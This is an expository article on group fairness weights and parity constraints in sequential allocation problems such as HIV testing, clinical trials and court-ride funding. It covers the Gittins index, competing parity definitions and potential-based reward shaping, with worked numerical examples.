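# Group fairness weights and parity constraints in sequential allocation: when the optimality guarantee survives

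## Sequential allocation, and three meanings of "preserving optimality"

Sequential allocation is the problem of handing out a scarce resource one unit at a time, when the result of each unit arrives before the next decision and can change it. For example, a health team chooses where to park its only van each morning, a physician running a trial chooses which treatment the next patient gets, or a clinic short of kits chooses whom to test next. Statisticians have studied such problems since the 1930s and have a well-developed theory of optimal rules. Fairness becomes a concern because a rule designed to find as many cases as possible may reach one group late or rarely. A designer can respond by changing the reward or by adding a requirement. Whether the resulting rule is still optimal depends on which of at least three meanings of "optimal" is used.

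Some sequential allocation methods are already in use. *Using Bandit Algorithms to Maximize SARS-CoV-2 Case-Finding* describes a programme in Columbus, Ohio, that guided community testing for the coronavirus with a sequential algorithm first built to find undiagnosed HIV infections. Kangaslahti, Choo and colleagues (2026), in *Policy-Embedded Graph Expansion*, aim to bring a sequential HIV-testing method into South African clinics with few kits and staff. Clinical trials are the textbook motivation for the theory, yet Villar, Bowden and Wason (2015), in *Multi-armed Bandit Models for the Optimal Design of Clinical Trials*, found that nobody had applied it to an actual trial.

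### States, rewards and beliefs

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process, described in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026). It has a set of states, each describing a possible current situation, and a set of actions. Each action earns a reward and moves the process to a new state with known probabilities. A policy is a rule for choosing the next action from everything observed so far. Its value is the expected sum of its rewards, with a reward earned *t* steps from now multiplied by β^*t*, where β is a discount factor between 0 and 1. An optimal policy has the highest value, so whether a policy is optimal depends on the reward function, the discount factor and the set of permitted policies.

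Discounting makes early results count for more. *Adaptive Frontier Exploration on Graphs with Applications to Network-Based Disease Testing* (Choo, Pan and colleagues, 2025) justifies discounting in HIV testing by the clinical benefit of early diagnosis and the risk of sudden funding cuts. The second reason has an exact mathematical counterpart in *The Multi-Armed Bandit, with Constraints* (Denardo, Feinberg and Rothblum, 2012), which replaces the discount factor with a chance that the whole process stops after each step. A discount factor of 0.9 then describes a clinic with a one-in-ten chance of closing for good each night, and the discounted value is the expected number of cases it finds before closing.

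The options share a budget, so choosing one leaves less for the others. In the simplest version, the budget allows one action per step, such as giving one patient a treatment or testing one person that day. Without that limit, the clinic could test everyone at once and there would be no allocation problem.

Decision-makers usually cannot observe the facts that matter most. A clinic does not know who is infected, so its policy cannot depend on infection status, but it can depend on a belief state, which is the set of probabilities the decision-maker currently assigns to the unknown facts. After each observation, Bayes' rule updates these probabilities by multiplying the prior probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the observation under that hypothesis, then rescaling the results to sum to one.

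Villar and colleagues use a case where updating a belief only requires counting. The belief about a treatment's unknown success rate is a Beta distribution with parameters *s* and *f*. A success adds one to *s*, a failure adds one to *f*, and the expected success rate is *s*/(*s* + *f*). Starting from (1, 1), where every rate is equally likely, one success moves the belief to (2, 1) and the expected rate from one half to two thirds. The same method would work for a testing site of unknown prevalence. Gonsalves, Copple and colleagues (2018) simulated a similar problem in *Bayesian adaptive algorithms for locating HIV mobile testing services*, where a mobile service has to find hotspots of undetected infection in a city. Each day at a site yields some diagnoses and some information about whether it is worth testing there another day.

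### Arms and the Gittins index

The literature calls each option an arm, after the lever of a slot machine, and the whole problem a multi-armed bandit. An arm may be a treatment, a site or a person. In principle, dynamic programming can find the best policy by working backwards from the last step and comparing every action in every possible combination of belief states. The difficulty is the number of combinations. Under a formula given by Villar and colleagues, three treatments and a horizon of 100 patients require about 1.1 billion evaluations.

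In 1974 John Gittins and David Jones showed that most of this work is unnecessary for an important class of problems. An index policy gives each available arm a number computed from that arm alone and picks the arm with the highest number. Gittins and Jones found an index that makes such a policy optimal. For the same 100-patient horizon, the computation takes roughly 4,900 evaluations regardless of the number of treatments, because the same table of index values applies to every treatment.

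The Gittins index of an arm in state *x* is

$$G(x)=\sup_{\tau\ge 1}\frac{\mathbb{E}_x\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\tau-1}\beta^t R(X_t)\right]}{\mathbb{E}_x\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\tau-1}\beta^t\right]}$$

Here *R*(*X_t*) is the reward from using the arm when it is in state *X_t*, and τ is a stopping rule, which specifies when to abandon the arm based only on the results seen so far. The numerator is the expected discounted reward collected before stopping, and the denominator is the expected discounted time spent. The index is the highest value of this ratio, or rate of return, that any stopping rule can achieve. *Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits* (Lattimore, 2015) equivalently describes the index as the highest price per round that a rational player should pay for the right to play the arm and quit at will.

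The index is higher than a treatment's expected success rate because the physician can stop using the treatment. With a discount of 0.99, Villar and colleagues report an index of about 0.87 for an untried treatment with belief (1, 1), although its expected success rate is only 0.5. A treatment with three successes and one failure has belief (4, 2) and an expected rate of 0.67, but its index is lower, at about 0.85. The optimal policy therefore starts with the untried treatment, since the physician can drop it after a few patients if it does poorly, and many patients can still benefit if it does well. The gap between the index and the expected rate shrinks as evidence accumulates. At (6, 6), the expected rate is still 0.5, but the index has fallen to about 0.65.

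Papers scale the index differently, so their numbers aren't always directly comparable. Denardo and colleagues divide by a different denominator, and Choo and colleagues define the index as a one-off payment for giving up further play. Both choices multiply the ratio above by 1/(1 − β), which is 10 when β = 0.9. Both scales rank the arms the same way.

### What the index theorem assumes

In *The Gittins Index*, Scully and Terenin (2025) state that when the guarantee applies, a policy is optimal if and only if it always selects an arm of maximal index. They also call the theorem "rather fragile", and a fairness rule can violate one of its conditions.

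The decision-maker uses one arm at a time, and the waiting arms do not change. If a person may become infected while waiting for a test, this condition fails and the problem becomes a restless bandit, for which the Gittins optimality guarantee no longer holds. An arm that yields a reward or penalty while idle also violates the condition.

The arms must also be independent. *Some results on the Gittins index for a normal reward process* states this condition in Bayesian terms. The prior must be a product of separate priors, one for each arm, so that a result on one arm gives no information about another. Two sexual partners are not independent, nor are two neighbourhoods in the same outbreak. *The Gittins index is optimal for dynamic allocation with conditionally independent filtrations* (2023) requires only a form of conditional independence, and Choo and colleagues prove that an index policy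 is optimal for people linked in a network without loops (discussed in a later section). Baas, Boucherie and Braaksma (2023) note in *A Sampling-Based Gittins Index Approximation* that optimality is no longer guaranteed for dependent arms in general.

The remaining condition is that the classic theorem needs an infinite horizon and a constant discount factor. Lattimore gives counterexamples to an earlier paper's unproved claim that the index strategy stays optimal over a fixed number of rounds. A programme with 500 kits and no discounting therefore cannot rely on the theorem, though an index rule may still perform well there. However, Scully and Terenin prove optimality without discounting for problems that end once an arm reaches a final state, such as a search that stops when the searcher accepts an offer.

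### A clinic with two people

A small example shows how the meanings of "optimal" differ. A clinic runs one test a day, with a discount factor of 0.9 per day. Person A belongs to group 1 and is positive with probability 0.30. Person B belongs to group 2 and is positive with probability 0.20. A positive test earns 1, a negative test earns 0, and the clinic can earn nothing more after testing both people. The two infections are independent, so A's result doesn't change B's probability.

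Testing A first is worth 0.30 + 0.9 × 0.20 = 0.48, and testing B first is worth 0.20 + 0.9 × 0.30 = 0.47, so the clinic should start with A. The gap of 0.01 is the difference between the two probabilities (0.10) times the fraction of value lost to a day's delay (0.1).

The index gives the same answer. A single test of A has expected reward 0.30 and takes one unit of time, a ratio of 0.30. Staying with A for a second day adds time but no reward, so the ratio drops to 0.30/1.9, about 0.16. The best rule is therefore to stop after one test, which makes A's index 0.30. By the same reasoning, B's is 0.20. With only one test each, there is no reason to favour the lesser-known arm. Ordering two people doesn't require a theorem, but this example lets us check every number by hand when the reward changes.

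### Three things "fairness preserves optimality" can mean

A group weight multiplies the reward earned from members of one group. A parity constraint requires some average, such as tests per person or the share of cases found, to be equal or nearly equal across groups. Weights are easier to start with, because the best policy that satisfies a parity constraint may have to choose at random among several rankings.

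Suppose the clinic decides that a case found in group 2 should count double. B's test now has an expected reward of 0.40.

| Order of testing | Cases found, group 1 | Cases found, group 2 | Original reward | Reward with weight 2 on group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A first | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.48 | 0.66 |
| B first | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.47 | 0.67 |

All the entries are expected discounted values. With the weight in place the clinic should test B first. Has fairness preserved optimality?

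The phrase can mean *same policy*, i.e. the best policy for the original reward is still the best one after the fairness change. That is false here, because the clinic used to start with A and now starts with B, which lowers the original reward by 0.01 from 0.48, about 2 per cent. Grand-Clément notes that multiplying all rewards by the same positive number leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged, but a group weight multiplies only some rewards. A small weight may still leave the order unchanged. If cases in group 2 counted 1.2 times, B's index would rise to 0.24, still below A's 0.30. The clinic would still test A first, so the weight would neither reduce the original reward nor benefit group 2.

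The phrase can also mean *same method*, where the algorithm that computed the optimal policy before still computes an exactly optimal policy for the new reward. This is true of the doubled weight because every condition of the index theorem still holds. B's weighted reward depends only on B, the two people are still independent, and a person's state still doesn't change while they wait. The new indices are 0.30 and 0.40, so the rule picks B, and the resulting weighted value of 0.67 is the highest available. The policy has changed, however, and the expected discounted number of cases found has fallen. Choo and colleagues write that weighting successful identifications in protected groups will "preserve optimality guarantees on trees", and their argument supports the *same method* reading. A health department would be mistaken to take the sentence to mean that the weight does not reduce the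 number of diagnoses.

Under the last reading, *no waste*, the outcome is Pareto-efficient between the groups, meaning that no other policy does better for one group without doing worse for the other. This reading considers each group's cases found separately, without adding them together. Testing A first gives the groups 0.30 and 0.18, while testing B first gives them 0.27 and 0.20. Each order is better for one group, so neither is wasteful. Leaving the first day idle and then testing A and B in turn would be wasteful, because it yields 0.27 and 0.162, less for both groups than starting with A immediately.

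The "same method" and "no waste" meanings are connected. Grand-Clément states the general result that a policy which maximises a weighted sum with strictly positive weights is Pareto-efficient. If another policy helped one group and harmed no other, it would have a higher weighted sum, so the first policy would not have been the maximum. The weights must be strictly positive because, with a weight of zero on group 2, the clinic could test A and never test B without lowering the weighted sum.

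The converse does not always hold. If the decision-maker may not randomise, some efficient outcomes are not optimal under any weighting. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) gives an example with four actions and two objectives. One action yields 1 and 0, another 0.5 and 0.5, and a third 0.65 and 0.30; the fourth is inferior throughout. The third action is efficient because no other action beats it on both objectives. But at every weighting either the first or the second scores higher, so a designer who searches only by adjusting weights will never find the third.

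Efficiency is also a weak requirement, since a policy that always serves group 1 first may be efficient, and so may one that always serves group 2 first. *Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning* (2020) criticizes weighted sums because they give no control over how balanced the result will be. In the clinic, for example, group 2 receives 0.18 at a weight of 1.2 and 0.20 at a weight of 2, and no weight yields anything in between unless it produces an exact tie and the clinic draws lots.

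## Choosing what should be equal between groups

A health department that asks for a "fair" testing programme has to say what should be equal. Equal tests per person and equal shares of cases found usually conflict, so the designer has to choose a goal before choosing an algorithm.

### Five goals for a testing programme

*Equal testing rates* give members of both groups the same chance of a test. The literature calls this demographic parity or statistical parity.

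*An equal share of true cases found* means that infected people have the same chance of a diagnosis in every group. This is equality of opportunity. *Fair Algorithms for Learning in Allocation Problems* (Elzayn, Jabbari and colleagues, 2018) adapts it to scarce resources and calls an allocation α-fair if the groups' chances of discovery differ by at most α. Equalising the share found also equalises the missed-case rate, which is one minus that share. The definition does not restrict how often uninfected people get tested.

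*Equal yield per test* means that the same fraction of tests comes back positive in each group. Cimpean, Orzan and colleagues (2025) define it for sequential decisions in *Fairness-Aware Reinforcement Learning (FAReL)*, where they call it predictive parity.

*Priority for the worse-off group* maximises the smaller of the two groups' scores, min(*u*₁, *u*₂), rather than making them equal. The score *u* is some measure of how well a group is doing.

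*A stated exchange rate* is the number of cases in one group that the designer would give up to find one more in the other. The doubled weight in the two-person clinic was an exchange rate of two to one.

### One table, three answers

Suppose each group has 1,000 members and the clinic has 550 test kits. Group 1 contains 500 high-risk people and group 2 contains 125. In both groups, 20 per cent of high-risk people and 4 per cent of everyone else are infected, so group 1 has 120 cases and group 2 has 60. The clinic knows who is at high risk and tests those people first within each group.

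| Goal met | Tests (group 1 / group 2) | Cases found | Share of cases found | Positives per 100 tests | Total found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal testing rates | 275 / 275 | 55 / 31 | 46% / 52% | 20 / 11 | 86 |
| Equal share found | 300 / 250 | 60 / 30 | 50% / 50% | 20 / 12 | 90 |
| Equal yield | 425 / 125 | 85 / 25 | 71% / 42% | 20 / 20 | 110 |

Each row meets one goal and fails the other two. With equal testing rates, the clinic tests every high-risk person in group 2 and uses another 150 kits on people who are rarely infected, while 225 high-risk people in group 1 go untested.

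The conflict between the first two goals depends on the clinic's ability to target. If it picked people at random within each group, 275 tests per group would find 27.5 per cent of the cases in each, so equal testing would also give equal opportunity. Elzayn and colleagues prove this for their random discovery model. Random testing would therefore reconcile the two goals here, but it would find only about 50 cases in total. At the opposite extreme, where every test finds a true case until none remain, fairness depends on how many cases each group has.

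Equal yield allows very uneven splits of the tests. The clinic could give group 2 only 50 tests and group 1 the other 500, and both yields would still be 20 per cent, but only 17 per cent of group 2's cases would be found. Every such split also finds 110 cases, the most that 550 kits can find, because in this example high-risk people are equally likely to be infected in both groups.

The conflict remains even if a designer treats people with the same risk alike, which Jo, Tang and colleagues (2022) call conditional statistical parity in *Fairness in Contextual Resource Allocation Systems*. Here it would mean testing 88 per cent of high-risk people in each group, which finds 73 per cent of group 1's cases and 37 per cent of group 2's. The gap remains because most of group 2's cases are among its low-risk members.

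Equal handouts can also leave unequal results when the groups start from different positions. Jo and colleagues discuss housing for homeless people in Los Angeles, where a 2018 report found that the allocation system matched Black and White people to housing at equal rates, yet Black people returned to homelessness more often than any other group. They prove that equal allocation and equal outcomes can hold together only if

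$$p\,(e_2-e_1)=b_1-b_2$$

where *p* is the fraction of each group that receives housing, *b* is the fraction of a group that would do well without it, and *e* is the average gain from receiving it. If 60 per cent of one group and 40 per cent of the other would do well unaided, and the agency can house half of each, then housing must help the second group by 40 percentage points more than the first. An agency controls *p* but usually neither of the other quantities. *Which* outcome measure it uses matters too. In administrative data from a regional homelessness system, *Trade-offs between Group Fairness Metrics in Societal Resource Allocation* (2022) reports that two measures, improvement and regret, disagreed on whether the existing allocation favoured households with children or those without.

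The allocation that gives priority to the worse-off group also depends on the measure. If *u* is the share of cases found, the best allocation for that group is the equal-share row in the table, which finds 50 per cent of cases in each group. If *u* is the number of missed cases, where fewer is better, the best allocation is the equal-yield row, which misses 35 people in each group.

An exchange rate doesn't have this ambiguity, but a small change in the rate can shift the allocation abruptly. Moving one kit from a high-risk person in group 1 to a low-risk person in group 2 loses 0.20 expected cases and gains 0.04, a rate of five to one. For any weight on group 2 between 1 and 5, the clinic should choose 425 and 125 tests. Above 5, it should give every kit to group 2. The equal-share row is optimal only at a weight of exactly 5, where it ties with other allocations and the clinic must choose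 it from among them. This is why parity goals may require mixing policies.

### When the groups have to be equal

The table counts tests over a whole programme. *Remembering to Be Fair* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2023) gives an example where such totals are not enough. Two countries each receive 40,000 vaccine doses over four months. Under one plan, each gets 10,000 every month. Under the other, country A gets 20,000 a month for the first two months and country B gets the same for the last two, which leaves B unprotected for two months.

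Alamdari and colleagues distinguish long-term fairness, which is assessed only at the end, from periodic fairness, assessed at fixed intervals, and anytime fairness, assessed after every step. A designer may also tie the assessments to events, such as the delivery of each million doses.

Discounting makes a whole-run measure reflect some of this timing. Wen, Bastani and Topcu (2019), in *Fairness with Dynamics*, define demographic parity as equality of expected discounted averages over the entire process. With a monthly discount factor of 0.9, the first vaccine plan gives A a discounted total of 38,000 doses and B 30,780, so it fails this version of parity even though the undiscounted totals are equal.

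A clinic with one test a day can't test both groups every day, so it has to compare them over a longer period. It also needs a record of past allocations, because today's infection probabilities alone don't show which group has received less testing. That record becomes part of the state, and an index computed from one person alone does not include it. *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons* (2025) describes a choice between step-by-step rules that ignore past allocations and full histories that can be infeasible to compute with. It proposes a record in which older allocations gradually count for less, so that the state does not grow with the length of the programme. Cimpean and colleagues use a sliding window of recent decisions instead.

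The designer must also choose between parity in expectation and realised parity. Suppose the clinic tosses a coin each morning to decide which group gets the test. Both groups have the same expected number of tests, but in about a third of ten-day periods, one group gets at least seven of the ten tests. Alternating between the groups gives exact equality every two days. Allocating a whole year's tests with a single toss would also satisfy parity in expectation, even though one group would get every test that year.

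The single toss satisfies a definition of fairness that compares expected averages. Alamdari and colleagues instead score each run for fairness and then average the scores. If the score is the number of tests received by the worse-served group, every run under the single toss scores zero, so the policy's average is also zero. The clinic can most easily promise realised parity in tests, which it controls, but it cannot do so for cases found, because chance affects who turns out to be infected.

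### The case for starting from consequences

Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2024) argue in *Learning to Be Fair* that a designer should not begin with a parity rule. Their example is a hypothetical programme in Santa Clara County, California, that would pay for public defenders' clients to travel to court. A missed court date can lead to an arrest warrant and weeks or months in jail. The obvious way to spend the money is to estimate how much a ride would raise each client's chance of appearing, divide that by the cost of the ride, and fund rides for the clients with the highest ratios until the budget runs out.

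This ranking favours people who live near the courthouse, and the county's Vietnamese clients tend to live farther away than its White clients. The study used data on 65,193 court dates from 2017 to 2023 to model each client's chance of appearing without help. It assumed that rides cost $5 per mile each way and that everyone who received one would appear. Under the ranking, average spending from an annual budget of $50,000 was $6.86 per White client and $4.54 per Vietnamese client.

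Equal spending would remove the gap, but it would buy fewer rides. Suppose a ride raises the chance of appearing in court by 25 percentage points and costs $20 for one group and $40 for another that lives farther away. Moving $1,000 to the more distant group replaces 50 rides with 25, and about 12 extra appearances with about 6. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues study this trade-off in a synthetic population of 5,000 Black and 5,000 White clients, with Black clients living farther from court on average. Equal spending produces fewer appearances than the maximum, and so does equalising the fraction of people who would benefit from a ride but don't get one. In a preprint, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2021) also find that allocating rides at random achieves parity but produces fewer appearances than a targeted policy could at the same level of parity.

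They propose asking stakeholders how much they care about each result and then maximising a utility function. When the concern is equal spending, the utility of a policy π is

$$U(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\big[r(X,\pi(X),Y)\big]-\sum_g \lambda_g\,\Big|\,\mathbb{E}\big[c(X,\pi(X))\mid g\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[c(X,\pi(X))\big]\Big|$$

Here *X* describes a client, π(*X*) is the help the client gets, *Y* records whether the client appears, *r* is the value of that result and *c* is the cost. The second part subtracts a penalty for each group *g* whose average spending differs from the overall average, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The programme maximises *U* while keeping average spending within its budget. If λ is zero, only the direct value of the results matters. Raising λ moves the policy towards parity, and the designer can choose how far to raise it.

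If *r* counts appearances, a λ of 0.004 makes a one-dollar gap between one group's average and the overall average count as much as four lost appearances per 1,000 clients. In simulations with an average budget of $5 per client, one learning algorithm spent $3.36 less than that average on Vietnamese clients when λ was zero, and $2.21 less when λ was 0.004. The penalty reduced the disparity by only about a third, as one would expect from a mild preference for equal spending. The study's description of the simulation gives λ as 0.0006, but its reported results use 0.004.

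Chohlas-Wood and colleagues asked 297 Americans which of five possible allocations of rides in the synthetic population they preferred. The vast majority would give up some appearances to spend more on Black clients. Answers varied widely among both Democrats and Republicans, but the average in each party was close to equal spending. The researchers emphasise the variation, which counts against imposing one rule everywhere. However, the averages suggest that a planner who chose spending parity in this case would have been near the middle of public opinion.

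### The defence of a simple rule

Defenders of parity can reply that using a utility function still leaves the hardest decision, which is how to set λ. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues themselves call inferring stakeholders' utility "a complex task in its own right", and note that people may be unwilling to say how much they would give up for demographic parity. They suggest asking people to choose between pairs of realistic scenarios and inferring the trade-off from their choices. Cimpean and colleagues also think the right trade-off is hard to specify in advance, and would have an algorithm compute a range of policies for stakeholders to choose from.

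Even a well-measured preference may be hard to defend in public. Explaining why λ is 0.004 and not 0.008 is much harder for an official than explaining that both neighbourhoods received the same number of tests per resident, which residents can check. Jo and colleagues say that stakeholders must be able to scrutinise and understand the fairness of such systems, and warn that even a perception of bias can reduce trust and participation, though they do not argue for equal allocation over equal outcomes.

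An audit of testing rates can miss poor choices about whom to test within a group, though. The clinic in the table could equalize testing rates by giving all of group 2's 275 tests to low-risk people. It would find 11 of the group's 60 cases instead of 31, and the audit would still show parity. Cimpean and colleagues raise a similar worry about hiring, where a firm could meet a quota by hiring under-qualified women and later cite their performance as a reason to hire men.

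A parity rule also implicitly trades cases found in one group for cases found in the other. Moving from the equal-yield row to equal testing would mean finding 6 more cases in group 2 and 30 fewer in group 1, again a ratio of five to one. A health department may decide that having a simple, verifiable rule justifies this trade-off. It should calculate the ratio before adopting the rule, and a complete calculation would include the rule's long-run effects.

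### What each goal requires the designer to observe

Equal testing rates are the easiest to audit, because the auditor needs only the size of each group and a log of who was tested. Auditing equal yield also requires the results of those tests, but not what untested people's results would have been.

Equalizing the share of cases found in each group requires an estimate of how many people in each group are infected, because nobody directly observes the total, which includes undiagnosed people. Public health agencies still use this kind of measure. UNAIDS's *2026-2031 Global AIDS Strategy* keeps the target that 95 per cent of people living with HIV should know their status. CDC, the US public health agency, divides the number of people with diagnosed HIV by an estimate of everyone living with it. It estimates infections, including undiagnosed ones, from patients' first CD4 count after diagnosis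 (a measure of the immune cells that HIV destroys) and a model of how quickly those cells decline.

Whether the programme counts as fair then depends on the estimate. If group 2 really had 80 cases instead of 60, the 30 cases found in the equal-share row would be 37.5 per cent of its total, and the programme would be unfair by its own standard. More testing records of the same kind may not reveal the error, because the clinic sees outcomes only for people it selected.

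Giving priority to the worse-off requires the data needed to calculate its measure *u*. If *u* counts missed cases, this is again an estimate of undiagnosed infection. Using a stated exchange rate requires the preferences themselves and a forecast of what each policy would achieve for each group. In the court programme, the forecast requires estimating how clients would behave with and without a ride.

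All five goals require records of group membership, at least for auditing. Whether decisions should also use it is a separate question. Jo and colleagues prove that a policy using group status alongside risk and treatment effects can make outcome gaps at least as small as a policy using every available feature except group status. But Chohlas-Wood and colleagues note that the law often bars policymakers from using race or other protected attributes to allocate resources, which may leave them with substitutes such as geography or income.

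## Reward changes that leave the best policy as it was

Before adopting a fairness change, a designer should check that it alters the allocation. In the two-person clinic, a weight of 1.2 on group 2 did not change the allocation. Some reward changes have no effect in any clinic. Some problems also need no fairness change, because a policy with the highest total is already the fairest by a broad family of measures.

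### Additions that cancel out

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that two kinds of reward change never affect which policies are optimal. One is multiplying every reward by the same positive number. The other is adding, at each step from a state *s* to the next state *s*′, the amount

$$F(s,s')=\beta\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

where β is the discount factor and Φ, called the potential, is a function that assigns a number to each state. Adding rewards to guide a learning algorithm is called reward shaping. In navigation, for example, the potential might rise as a robot nears its goal.

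The proof consists of adding up the extra rewards along any sequence of states:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\beta^t\big[\beta\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big]=\beta^T\,\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

Each state's potential is added on arrival and subtracted on departure, with the same discount, so the potentials of all states between the first and last cancel. If Φ is bounded, the last state's term shrinks to zero as *T* grows, leaving −Φ(*s*₀). Every policy starts from the same state, so every policy's value shifts by this amount and their ranking stays the same. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, notes that near-optimal policies stay near-optimal for the same reason.

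The potential can depend on group membership. Suppose the clinic sets Φ to 0.5 once it has tested B, the member of group 2, and to 0 before then. Testing B now earns a bonus of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and every later day brings a penalty, since the formula gives 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.5 = −0.05. Discounted back to the day of the test, the endless series of penalties adds up to −0.45, which exactly cancels the bonus.

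A flat bonus of 0.45 for testing a member of group 2 has no later charges:

| Order of testing | Original reward | With the potential | With a flat bonus of 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A first | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.885 |
| B first | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.92 |

The flat bonus makes it optimal to test B first. If the clinic may also repeat tests, the best policy for the new reward tests B forever and never tests A, because retesting B earns 0.45 every day, more than the 0.30 expected from testing A. Paying the bonus only once per person would prevent this, but B would still come first. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) likewise notes that paying a bonus once stops it from accumulating but can still change which course of action is preferred.

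Accumulating bonuses have caused problems in practice. Klassen describes a 1998 experiment in which researchers rewarded an agent for riding a simulated bicycle towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent learned to ride in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, trained agents to cross small grids while seeing only the cells around them. In 20 runs, the agents received a bonus for progress but no penalty for retreat, and none learned the task. In one version, moving back and forth between two neighbouring cells earned a discounted bonus of about 2.0, comparable to the reward for reaching the goal.

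### How far the theorem reaches

The cancellation holds for every sequence of states, so it does not depend on how much of the state the policy observes. Khabibullaev and Dandekar use this to extend the guarantee to agents with only partial observations. A potential based on group membership therefore leaves the best policy unchanged even when the policy cannot observe group membership.

The potential can also depend on what the decision-maker has learned. *BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) proves that a potential defined on the whole history of observations preserves the optimal way to learn under a given prior. A clinic could therefore add a potential that rises as its estimate of group 2's infection rate becomes more precise, without changing its optimal testing policy.

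A similar result holds when the designer scores each group separately. Mannion, Devlin and Mason (2017), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, prove that potential-based shaping does not alter the Pareto front, the set of Pareto-efficient outcomes. If each group's cases form one objective, the potential shifts that group's score by the same amount under every policy, so the same policies remain Pareto-efficient.

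In a programme that ends, the term for the last state no longer vanishes, so the added reward can change the best policy. Suppose the clinic has only one kit. With the potential above, testing B is worth 0.20 + 0.45 = 0.65 and testing A is worth 0.30, and the programme closes before any of the later deductions are made. The clinic would choose B, even though the added reward is potential-based. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two final states, worth 0 and 100, whose potentials are 1,000 and 10. The shaped rewards are 1,000β and 100 + 10β, so the state worth 0 has the higher shaped reward whenever β exceeds about 0.1. His remedy is to set the potential to zero wherever a run stops, which cancels any added reward the policy has accumulated. A testing programme with a fixed number of kits would have to do this after its last test.

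Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other change to the reward may alter the optimal policy unless the designer knows more about the environment. This means that no other form is safe in all environments. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, warns against reading it as a claim that every other change does harm. For example, the weight of 1.2 on group 2 fits neither of the two permitted forms but is safe in this clinic, where any positive weight below 1.5 leaves A first. At 1.5 the two orders tie, and above that, B goes first.

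Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give the exact condition for a single known environment. A new reward *R*₂ has the same optimal policies as the old one if and only if some function Ψ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R_2(s,a,S')+\beta\,\Psi(S')\big]\le\Psi(s)$$

for every state *s* and action *a*, with equality exactly when *a* was optimal under the old reward. Here *S*′ is the random next state and Ψ is the value function for the new reward. The condition therefore says that the actions that were best before are exactly the ones that are best now. Checking it generally means solving the new problem, so a designer with a good model may as well compute both policies and compare them.

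These results concern the best policy, and a system that is still learning may behave differently. Bahrpeyma describes a proof that, for simple learning algorithms, adding a potential has the same effect as raising the initial estimate of each state's value by that potential. A potential that favours states where group 2 has been served could thus steer early decisions towards group 2, but its influence would fade as results came in, so a designer cannot use a potential to produce a lasting redistribution. Khabibullaev and Dandekar measured such temporary effects in grids containing lava, where a potential based on straight-line distance to the goal more than doubled deaths in early training but left the optimal policy essentially unchanged.

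### Group weights without a shared budget

The theorem's rule about scaling does not cover group weights directly, but a designer can apply it to one person at a time. Suppose each person *i* is a separate decision process, where a policy π_*i* earns an expected discounted reward *V_i*(π_*i*). If the person's group *g*(*i*) has weight *w*, the programme maximises

$$\sum_i w_{g(i)}\,V_i(\pi_i)$$

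Without a common budget, the care one person receives does not limit anyone else's. The sum is then largest when each term is largest, and multiplying a term by a positive number does not change which π_*i* maximises it. Giving group 2 a weight of 2 or 1,000 therefore leads to the same care for everyone as a weight of 1.

Suppose a clinic has enough kits for everyone. Finding a case is worth 1, and the patient's discomfort from a test counts as a loss of 0.05, so the clinic should test anyone whose probability of infection exceeds 5 per cent. Doubling both numbers for group 2 leaves that threshold at 5 per cent. If the designer doubled only the value of finding a case, group 2's threshold would fall to 2.5 per cent. That may be reasonable if the 0.05 is money from a common fund instead of discomfort, but then the groups share a budget.

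The derivation also assumes that people do not affect one another and that nobody changes group. The first assumption can fail for infectious diseases, since treating one person may protect another. The second fails if the programme can move people between groups. For example, if an agency gives double weight to good outcomes among homeless people, the weighted reward may be higher when someone stays homeless than when they are housed.

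Finally, the policy must be able to use group membership. Suppose a programme can either mail people a home test or invite them to a clinic, and has plenty of both. In group 1, 60 per cent would complete a home test and 50 per cent would attend the clinic. In group 2, 30 per cent would complete the test and 45 per cent would attend. A policy that can use group membership mails tests to group 1 and invites group 2, whatever the weights. If the law forbids this and nothing else in the records distinguishes people, the programme must treat everyone the same way. With 70 per cent of people in group 1, 51 per cent of the population would complete a home test and 48.5 per cent would attend the clinic, so the programme mails tests to everyone. Doubling group 2's weight raises the score for home tests to 0.60 and the score for invitations to 0.62, so the programme switches to invitations.

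In the two-person clinic, the weight mattered because A and B competed for the same day. In *Fair Resource Allocation in Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes*, Tu, Adulyasak and colleagues (2024) study the general case, where resource limits link processes that would otherwise run independently. A designer can therefore first check whether the limit binds. If it does not, and the policy can use group membership, adjusting the weight does not change the best policy.

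### When all arms are identical

Even when the budget does bind, a fairness objective may leave the optimum where it was. Tu and colleagues prove this for identical arms and a family of objectives called generalised Gini functions. To compute one, list the arms' expected values from lowest to highest, *v*₍₁₎ ≤ … ≤ *v*₍*N*₎, and take

$$G_w(v)=\sum_{k=1}^{N}w_k\,v_{(k)},\qquad w_1\ge w_2\ge\dots\ge w_N\ge 0,\quad \sum_k w_k=1$$

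These weights are assigned by rank, so the largest always goes to whichever arm is worst off, while a group weight stays with a named group. Equal weights give the plain average, and putting all the weight on the lowest value counts only the worst-off arm.

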